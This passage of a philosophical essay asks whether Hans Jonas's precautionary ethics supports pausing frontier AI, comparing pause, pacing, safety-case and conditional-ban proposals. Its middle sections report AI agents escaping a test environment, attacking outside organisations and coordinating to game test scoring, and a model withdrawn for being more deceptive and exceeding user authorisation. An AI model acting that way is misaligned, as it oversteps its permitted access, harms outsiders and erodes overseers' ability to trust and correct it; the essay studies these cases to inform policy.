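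### What the sceptics say

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the first condition. It examines 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and finds many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, and one stipulated that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered who would own the machines, what infrastructure they would need or how institutions would respond. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil are all affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Grunwald also works.

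Bareis and colleagues also borrow an objection from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann that applies to Jonas's whole method. Someone says that if a technology became possible, terrible things would follow, and soon people are discussing those things as though the technology were already possible. The heuristics of fear encourages this mistake. Jonas's defenders can answer that the heuristic is only a way to find out what people value, and that they need separate evidence before they forbid anything. In practice, it is hard to keep the fear that reveals what people value from being treated as evidence for a ban.

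The review has two gaps that weaken it as an argument that the danger is unrealistic. It leaves out work that was not peer reviewed, although the reviewers acknowledge that such work dominates the debate. Its search also ended in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026. If the literature about a danger is poor, that is a reason to distrust the literature, but it is only weak evidence about whether the danger is realistic.

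Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a positive alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very useful inventions. They also distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. In a thought experiment, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that wrecks the world to make as many paper clips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system with so little common sense would fail at minor jobs long before anybody put it in charge of an important one.

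This is a good reply to the paper-clip story, and it suggests ordinary remedies such as testing, limited access and backup systems. The reply is weaker for a system that performs well in tests and then takes access nobody gave it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, does not think large language models can lead to human-level intelligence, a view he repeated to the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. If he is right, the danger will come later or from another kind of system. But a pause on frontier AI would cover systems of any design, so his view affects the timing of a pause more than the argument for one. It also seems possible for a system to be dangerous even if it is less capable than people in many ways. Mother Jones describes the leading models as already superhuman at mathematics and very good at breaking into computers.

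Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment from Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as low. That is some reason to think this model will not escape its makers' control, though Anthropic also sells the model. The rating provides little evidence about later models, the ones a pause would prevent.

The sceptics show that much of the writing on extinction assumes what it ought to prove, but they have not shown that loss of control is a fantasy, a claim that has become much harder to argue since the summer of 2026.

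### Can people recover from a loss of control?

Nobody can undo extinction, so the second condition is about whether the steps leading to it can be reversed. Yudkowsky's case depends on developers not getting a second try. If they can notice that they have lost control of a system and regain control, they can learn from their failures as other engineers do.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their findings. Some 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and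 about 700 joined the attack. Their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored and game it.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on the 16th, but OpenAI did not establish until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations, three in all, during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, Anadolu Agency reported.

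These cases show that a developer can be wrong about whether a system is isolated, and can take days or months to find out. They also show large numbers of agents cooperating on something nobody had asked them to do. Developers reward agents for good scores, and these agents pursued a good score by means the developers had not intended, which required no hatred of humans. Alignment researchers had been predicting this failure.

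The developers contained each incident, however, and such incidents are still very far from causing extinction. A system that meant to do lasting damage would have to keep running after people tried to stop it and then find a way to kill them. The agents in July did neither. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that even the collapse of civilisation would not amount to extinction, because scattered groups of people might survive it. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore also has to explain what would kill the survivors. Extinction could also happen without a collapse first, as with Yudkowsky's organisms built to order, but the prediction would then depend entirely on that one mechanism.

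The incidents can be read in two ways. The reassuring reading is that people found the failures, stopped them and can now build better barriers, which is the slow trial and error that Jonas thought modern technology had given up. The other is that containment worked on agents that were only trying to score well on a test and made little effort to hide. People caught the failures they know about, but they may have missed others.

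Which reading is right depends partly on how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one could happen. That expectation is reasonable if years separate the smaller disasters from the large one. It is much less reasonable if AI is speeding up its own development, because safeguards designed after one incident would then have to contain systems far more capable than those that caused it.

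Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He later said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the view that an overthrow could come that soon an outlier, and notes that most people who worry about extreme risks think they are still a few years away.

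Extinction is certainly irreversible, but loss of control has not been shown to be. An agent that escapes for a weekend has not done anything irreversible. Loss of control meets the second condition only if a future system could prevent people from correcting it, and nobody has yet seen a system do that. Jonas would have answered that people may not wait to see it, because by then it might be too late to correct the system. This reply is strong as long as the evidence makes such a system a realistic prospect, and the July breach has made it more realistic than it was in 2023.

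### Existence and essence

The AI Impacts figure of 10 per cent is for extinction or permanent disempowerment, not extinction alone. This makes it less useful for forecasting extinction, but it matters less for Jonas's argument because his rule protects the essence of humanity as strictly as its existence.

On Jonas's account, humanity would lose what matters most if machines made every important decision and could not be removed from power, even if people lived on contentedly. People who can no longer affect anything important have little left to be responsible for, so permanent disempowerment counts as the end of "genuine human life". The objection in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not apply to this risk, because machines could hold power permanently without killing everyone.

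In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) describes a much slower loss. He doesn't cite Jonas, but he thinks AI endangers "abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human". In his view, people who let algorithms decide whom to hire or who should get a loan will get worse at making such judgements. Recommendation systems leave less room for lucky accidents, and students who no longer write essays lose a way of learning to think. He considered fears of a cataclysm science fiction because AI only performed specific tasks and had no independent access to critical systems. AI agents in 2026 have weakened that argument, but his argument about human abilities doesn't depend on it.

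The danger he describes is certainly realistic. The AI Impacts respondents were also more worried about social harms like this than about rogue machines. Among them, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

It is hard to show that the slow loss meets the second condition. A school that has given up essays can bring them back, and an airline can have its pilots land by hand every month so that they keep the skill. Even an authoritarian government that uses AI to watch its citizens may eventually fall, as other authoritarian governments have. (The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.) It is also doubtful whether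 having fewer lucky encounters would amount to losing the essence of humanity. A life with fewer of them may be worse, but it is still human, and Jonas's ban loses its force if it covers every change for the worse.

Some gradual losses could become permanent without anyone choosing them. A finance ministry might let a model draft the budget, then stop training people who could check it, and find after thirty years that nobody could draft a budget without the model, even though each step had seemed sensible. Jonas's worry about the momentum of technology fits this case better than most sudden disasters.

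Even so, this erosion of judgement supports regulation more than a halt. The danger comes from how people use AI. Officials in a ministry could lose the ability to judge for themselves by relying on a model that already exists, and a pause in training would not prevent that. The remedy is to limit the work people hand over to AI and to keep enough people able to do it themselves. A strict reader of Jonas who considered this erosion a threat to humanity's essence would have to forbid many present uses of AI, which is far more than the 2023 letter asked for.

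The part of Jonas's rule that protects humanity's essence supports a halt to frontier training only if more capable systems could take power and keep it against people's will. His ban would then apply whether people died or only lost all say over their future, and the case for stopping would be as strong as the evidence that such systems are coming.

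## What would the argument require: a pause, a conditional ban or a slower pace?

Jonas's rule would forbid developers from building a system that could credibly end humanity, or take power from it for good, until they had strong reason to think the system would do neither. This amounts to a conditional ban. A fixed-length pause or a slower pace would satisfy the rule only if people used the time to remove the danger.

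Since late 2025, campaigners, employees of AI companies and the heads of those companies have proposed bans, slowdowns and preparations for a slowdown. They disagree about what should stop, for how long, and who should decide when work may resume.

### A pause for a fixed time

Suppose a training run carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. If developers wait six months and then carry out the run in the same way, the chance is still 1 per cent. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would therefore matter to Jonas only because of what people learned or built in the meantime.

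Amodei thinks researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023. In his September essay he writes that the question about pausing was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but the letter also included tasks for policymakers, and setting up a regulator does not require an advanced model.

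Amodei thinks the situation has changed because current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical capabilities, and they spent that time on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time, including more testing and more work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

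A supporter of a pause could use this argument too. If researchers can still learn so much from existing models, they can do so without anyone training stronger ones. Amodei could reply that findings about today's models may not hold for much stronger ones, so researchers must keep building to keep learning. But then his comparison with bacteria counts against his own plan, since we may learn as little about superintelligence from today's models as we learned about today's models from those of 2023.

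OpenAI has already tried short pauses. In August 2026 it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Other work connected with its Astra model had to wait until it met a tougher security standard. In September the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The wait for a tougher security standard is closer to what Jonas would want than the two-week pause, because it ends when the company has fixed the problem rather than after a set time.

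### A slower pace

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, is milder than its title. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) turned this into a call for a slowdown, but the sentence it quotes is about developing tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly conditional terms. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would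 need to slow it. (thezvi is the newsletter of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.)

The letter would not stop anything, so it does not satisfy Jonas's rule. But it does address his worry about the momentum of technology, since a government with no means of slowing AI development cannot follow his rule even if it accepts it.

Amodei wants to slow down now. By pacing, he means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so, while training and technical progress continue. His plan has three parts:

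- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

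OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses the word in the same sense. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", he wrote, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. He accepts that pacing has downsides but thinks it is worthwhile despite them.

Whether a slower pace lowers the risk depends on what the risk comes from. If each new generation of models carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over ten generations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent, whether those generations take five years or twenty. If developers use the extra time to cut the risk to 0.2 per cent per generation, the total falls to about 2 per cent. People who calculate expected value should welcome such a large reduction, but Jonas's ban would still forbid taking the remaining 2 per cent risk.

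A slowdown could satisfy Jonas's ban if developers took each step only once they had good evidence that it did not put humanity at stake. Amodei's requirement that outsiders confirm the safeguards partly meets this condition. However, a slowdown of this kind is a conditional ban that developers apply to each new model.

Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were not. He adds that the companies have not given evaluators quite the access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. By Jonas's standard, the promise puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since development continues until somebody convinces Anthropic that it is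 dangerous.

### A ban until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent in agreement, against 5 per cent who preferred the status quo.

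A conditional ban comes closest to what Jonas's argument requires. It would bar anyone from developing superintelligence until there is good reason to believe it will be safe, so critics would not have to prove that it will be dangerous. The AI Impacts survey shows that this condition isn't met today.

Jonas would have been wary of the condition about public support, since he thought even a unanimous vote could not make the venture permissible. But the statement also requires scientists to consider superintelligence safe. The public can therefore prevent it even if scientists approve, but cannot permit it without their approval, which is compatible with Jonas's rule.

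The statement is less clear about what has to stop. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and it is positive about useful AI tools. A company could therefore keep training more powerful models as long as it was not developing superintelligence. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, especially if AI systems do more and more of the research. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

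The House bill is better in that respect because it leaves the decision to a new federal department. But the department's safety rules would determine whether the halt satisfied Jonas.

### Safety cases before training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing each frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

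Like the superintelligence statement, a safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. This condition is close to line 4 of the argument.

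However, the developers would be judging the safety of their own training runs. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes OpenAI's proposed procedure. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The people in charge of the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious safety alert in time. Giving each manager a veto is stricter than requiring a majority vote, but all of them work for a company that wants to train the model.

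OpenAI does not seem to want governments to take over this role. It has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless people can do it safely and keep meaningful control. But the international standards it proposes would not automatically create licences or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

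OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. Yet Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. The decision therefore kept one product from customers without stopping the development behind it. Mowshowitz thinks the safety-case proposal would be far better than present practice if OpenAI fully implements it, but he doubts it would be enough.

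Safety cases also tolerate some risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* refers to systems that are "acceptably safe", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as equivalent to posing no unacceptable risk. Their use therefore depends on what counts as acceptable. A manager who followed Jonas strictly would have to reject any safety case that admitted a chance of extinction, however small.

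On 30 November, OpenAI extended the idea from single runs to levels of capability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and how far AI may surpass people would be subject to limits that could rise over time. To set the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of eight means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations at every step. The Greek site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become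 much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What stops | What ends it | Who decides | Does it satisfy Jonas's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The end of a period of at least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | Only if people use the time to remove the danger |
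| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not specified | Yes, if the consensus has good grounds |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Does not apply | Governments, with help from the companies | No, but it would make compliance easier |
| Amodei's pacing plan, September 2026 | Nothing, but companies take longer over each model | No end specified | Companies and outside evaluators, later governments | Only if the extra time removes the danger |
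| Safety cases, September 2026 | Frontier reinforcement learning runs without safety documentation | A safety case that passes review | The company's senior managers | Partly: the burden of proof is right, but some risk is acceptable |

### How could the ban ever end?

A conditional ban is in effect permanent if nobody can meet its condition. Suppose an accident has the same chance *p* of happening in every trial, and there have been *n* trials without one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the largest *p* still reasonably compatible with this record satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After a thousand trials without an accident, the chance could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. It would take three million such trials to bring this limit down to one in a million, and no number of trials would bring it to zero.

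The problem is worse with extinction, because a trial counts only if the system could have caused the disaster, so every informative trial would be a wager of the kind Jonas forbids. Trials of less capable systems are permissible, but they are weaker evidence about what a more capable one would do. If developers may take no risk with humanity's existence, they can never gather enough evidence to resume, and the ban becomes permanent. In practice it would be the indefinite halt that Yudkowsky asked for, although his reason was a confident forecast of disaster.

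The most promising reply uses the threshold of evidence that Jonas's ban needs anyway. If the ban applies only where there is a realistic threat to humanity, it should end when the threat is no longer realistic. An inspector who closed a building because of a cracked wall would let people back in once the wall was repaired, without demanding proof that it would stand forever. The 2023 letter's phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" suggests a similar standard, since courts convict on evidence short of certainty.

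For AI, this means showing that every credible route to disaster is blocked at some step. One such route requires a system to pursue aims its developers did not intend, hide this from them, and have enough power to resist correction. If developers could reliably monitor what a system was doing and stop it, they would block that route without needing millions of trials. This is presumably why OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring. But according to NDTV Profit, the company has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This condition could therefore be met in principle, but doing so may take a long time. Scientists would also have to understand these systems well enough to know that they had not overlooked a route.

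A second possible reply is to compare the risk from AI with the natural risks humanity already faces. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 300,000 years of asteroids, volcanoes and natural epidemics. By the same calculation as before, the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 3/300,000, or one in 100,000. (This is a little too optimistic, because nobody would be here to count the years if humanity had died out.) One might allow an AI system if it added much less than one in 100,000 to the yearly risk of extinction.

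This reply usefully gives a number, but it is hard to see why a natural risk should entitle anyone to add another. A factory may not poison a river on the grounds that it will kill fewer people than lightning does. Jonas was concerned with what people may choose to put at risk, and nobody chooses the risk from asteroids. Researchers also disagree so much about the chance of disaster that nobody can currently tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a hundred. The comparison is more useful as a guide to which risks people can reasonably disregard than as a test that a developer could pass.

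Supporters of a ban could also accept that it might be permanent. A permanent halt to all AI research would be very hard to justify, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would still leave people with every weaker system, including many that do not exist yet. Societies already treat some technologies, such as human cloning, as things they may never pursue. OpenAI's pledge to give up superintelligence rather than human control also makes sense only if never building superintelligence is acceptable. The exit problem is therefore a stronger objection to a broad ban than to a narrow one, though a narrow ban needs a way to recognise superintelligence before anyone builds it.

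### Jonas and the recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists had faced a smaller version of this problem in Jonas's lifetime. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after colleagues worried that such bacteria might escape and spread the tumour genes to people. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards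 better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, though they had not proved it was safe. They decided laboratories should match their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, using sealed facilities for the riskier ones and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

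Two months after the guidelines came out, Jonas argued in *Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest* (Hastings Center Report, 1976) that freedom of thought does not automatically cover experiments. He reasoned that modern scientists learn by intervening in the world, which makes them as accountable as anyone else who acts. This argument fits AI very well. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, an experiment meant only to measure a danger harmed outsiders.

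The essay's argument supports the 1974 decision to pause, but it also gives some reason to criticise how the pause ended. If experiments are public acts, the public should have a say in them, but most of the people who decided at Asilomar wanted to do the research. The organisers also kept human genetic engineering off the agenda, although it was one of the things Jonas feared most. The objection about who decides also applies to a safety case that only a company's own managers review.

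Jonas's later standard would probably have permitted scientists to resume the research. People feared new epidemics and cancers, which would have been terrible but would hardly have ended humanity. But the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned in 1976 that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped, so at least some of the danger seemed irreversible. Someone who thought that such an organism might even remotely threaten the whole species would have had to keep the moratorium going and give up the synthetic insulin that came from this research a few years later.

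Asilomar shows that a conditional pause can end without proof of perfect safety, but AI developers could not easily copy it. The biologists were relatively few, worked largely with public money and had not yet built an industry on the technique. The organisms they had to contain also could not plan an escape, whereas AI agents have already escaped from a test environment. Biologists could also test their fears on a small scale. In the late 1970s, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria and found that the mice did not become infected. No comparable experiment exists for a system that might take power from people, because a test realistic enough to settle the question would require building the system first.

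## Does precaution also count against pausing?

A halt until developers have shown their systems to be safe could last for decades. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and other dangers would remain during that time, and the halt might add new ones, for example by driving research into secret laboratories. So precaution counts against pausing as well as for it. How much it counts against pausing depends mostly on whether pausing could also end humanity, because Jonas did not let smaller losses weigh against the loss of humanity.

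### Risks on every side

Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) contains the best-known version of this objection. Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent in its strongest forms because every option carries risks, so the principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between". Somebody who avoids flying may drive instead without considering the risk of a crash, and somebody who refuses a drug because of its side effects still has the disease. In Sunstein's view, such people are cautious about one risk and have overlooked another.

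A threshold of evidence answers Neil Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle, because he relied on catastrophes that are merely conceivable. It does not answer Sunstein's similar-looking objection, because many of the risks he means are ordinary and well documented. Sunstein notes that President George W. Bush defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq in precautionary terms, saying that it would be too late to act once threats had fully materialised. *A Concluding Note* (2005), which ends the book, gives that war as a possible example of a precaution that increased the danger. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres outside an agreement has the same structure, since he accepts some risk of nuclear war to lower the risk from AI.

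Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's objection to AI in general. AI has already helped scientists develop vaccines and model how proteins fold, so rules that hold it back could also harm health. The site concludes that precaution offers little more than the advice "Better safe than sorry", but that this is decent advice when experts are talking about an apocalypse.

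Sunstein never opposed all precautions. *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005), another chapter of his book, proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When people face a possible catastrophe and cannot say how probable it is, he thinks they might do best to follow maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he called that rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) developed his 2005 concession, arguing that officials may need maximin when they lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

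By 2024 he was applying these ideas to AI. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* he suggests that officials who cannot estimate probabilities should still ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by ruling it out. With AI, extinction is far worse than the other bad outcomes, but ruling out the worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

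Sunstein also considers a society facing twenty hazards that could each be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and that are each expensive to remove. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much on one of them that it has nothing left for lesser hazards that are 90 per cent likely to strike. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable where it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

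He does not say whether these measures could include a pause. For most problems, he prefers that officials weigh costs against benefits. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on his book, grants that his criticism of precaution has merit but argues that his proposals do not solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis. Those problems are especially bad with extinction, because the result of the analysis depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

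### How a pause might backfire

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity raised the same kind of objection soon after the 2023 letter, in *Moratoire artificiel*, an essay in the French magazine Esprit. Innerarity (2023) asks whether anyone can be sure that leaving AI models unimproved for a while is less risky than improving them. Nobody could check that training had stopped, so it might continue in secret, and a fairly open field would become opaque. A halt would benefit companies that already had large language models. Everyone else would keep using the existing, flawed models while better ones were delayed.

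Of these effects, only secrecy could plausibly contribute to extinction, if a hidden project built something dangerous and no outsider noticed. The field was less open than Innerarity suggests, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the details of its training. But secret training would still be harder to supervise than announced training.

Innerarity does not share the fear of losing control expressed in the letter. He asks how the threat can be so serious if six months are enough to neutralise it. This is a good question, but it supports a longer pause as much as it supports none. He would rather regulate AI while development continues, and he borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship at sea because they can't return to port. The image fits the repair of existing faults, but it fits AI less well if the next planned improvement could itself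 be catastrophic.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, worries more than Innerarity about sudden leaps in what AI can do, and opposes a pause partly for that reason. Her *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the fact that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time and have to build it, find the faults and correct them. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have left alignment researchers to test their ideas on models that, in her view, developers could already align pretty well. Before 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they relied on theory and small experiments, and she thinks little of that work turned out to be useful.

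This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. As Amodei argues, researchers can learn much more from today's models. If developers paused now, alignment researchers could still study agents that escape from test environments.

Belrose also worries about the end of a pause. Most proposals would stop the training of larger models but not the development of better chips. From 2006 to 2021, she writes, the computing power that a given sum of money could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a company that resumed training after a ten-year pause could buy sixteen times as much computing power for the same money. Without the pause, this increase would have arrived in steps, and developers could have used each well-tested model to help them check the next. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps.

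Governments could soften the jump by lifting the pause gradually. If they let developers double the computing power of their training runs every six months, the sixteenfold increase would take two years. That is much better than an overnight jump, but still five times as fast as the chips improved. Belrose also doubts that politicians would keep to a careful timetable, especially if countries outside the pause were catching up. On the other hand, companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy better chips, so manufacturers might improve them more slowly. A stricter pause could also restrict the chips themselves, as Yudkowsky proposed.

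Like Innerarity, Belrose expects some research to move underground or abroad. She adds that the researchers who leave would be the ones who care least about safety. She would oppose even a pause that every country joined, because she thinks the global authority enforcing it would make a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely, and such a tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe.

Belrose puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, because governments do not halt most new technologies. A commenter on a repost of Belrose's essay replies that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who shows that AI does has supplied most of the proof. In the same debate, Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, asked for a pause on large training runs under an agreement among countries and international corporations. Such a pause would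 not simply move research from careful countries to careless ones, although Belrose doubts that anyone could arrange it.

Others saw a pause as a stopgap that would give governments time to agree on stronger rules. In the comments under her essay, Belrose replied that those rules might never come, and asked whether the pause would then be worse than no pause at all. Supporters need to answer this, since the pause they get may be much clumsier than the one they designed.

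In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, addresses the fear that a pause might never end. She thinks the danger of stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the danger of stopping it too little. She compares people who worry about never restarting to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She is probably right that people would not forget about a technology as useful as AI, but that doesn't answer Belrose's worry about who would hold power during the pause.

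Belrose's optimism about alignment also drew criticism. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and training adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance. Belrose infers that training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan doesn't improve the model's scores. A commenter on her essay objected that researchers can't yet tell a model that behaves well in any reasonable environment from one that has learned to behave well only in training. The events of July 2026 support this objection, since OpenAI's agents tried to get good scores in ways their developers had not wanted.

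When Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). If he or Belrose is right, a pause would increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

### Dangers that AI might remove

Other things could end humanity even during a well-designed pause. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk lasts as long as a particular situation does, so a world with nuclear weapons runs more risk the longer it keeps them. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as building the first superintelligence. If that transition would end some state risks, postponing it means living with them for longer.

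Advanced AI might, for example, design a vaccine within days of an outbreak or help states check whether rivals are keeping to a disarmament treaty. Innerarity also mentions the fight against climate change. In New Humanist's winter 2025 issue, Bostrom calls superintelligence "the big unlock" and says any path to a really great future must eventually pass through it. This is mostly a claim about benefits, but a civilisation that never reaches a safer state must also keep surviving its current dangers.

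One can put the trade-off into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes extinction if developers build it now, and *q* the chance that it does so if they build it after a pause of *T* years. Let *r* be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes that AI would remove. If developers go ahead now, humanity survives with probability 1 − *p*. If they wait, humanity first has to survive *T* years of the other dangers and then the arrival of AI. Pausing therefore raises the chance of survival when

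(1 − *r*)ᵀ × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

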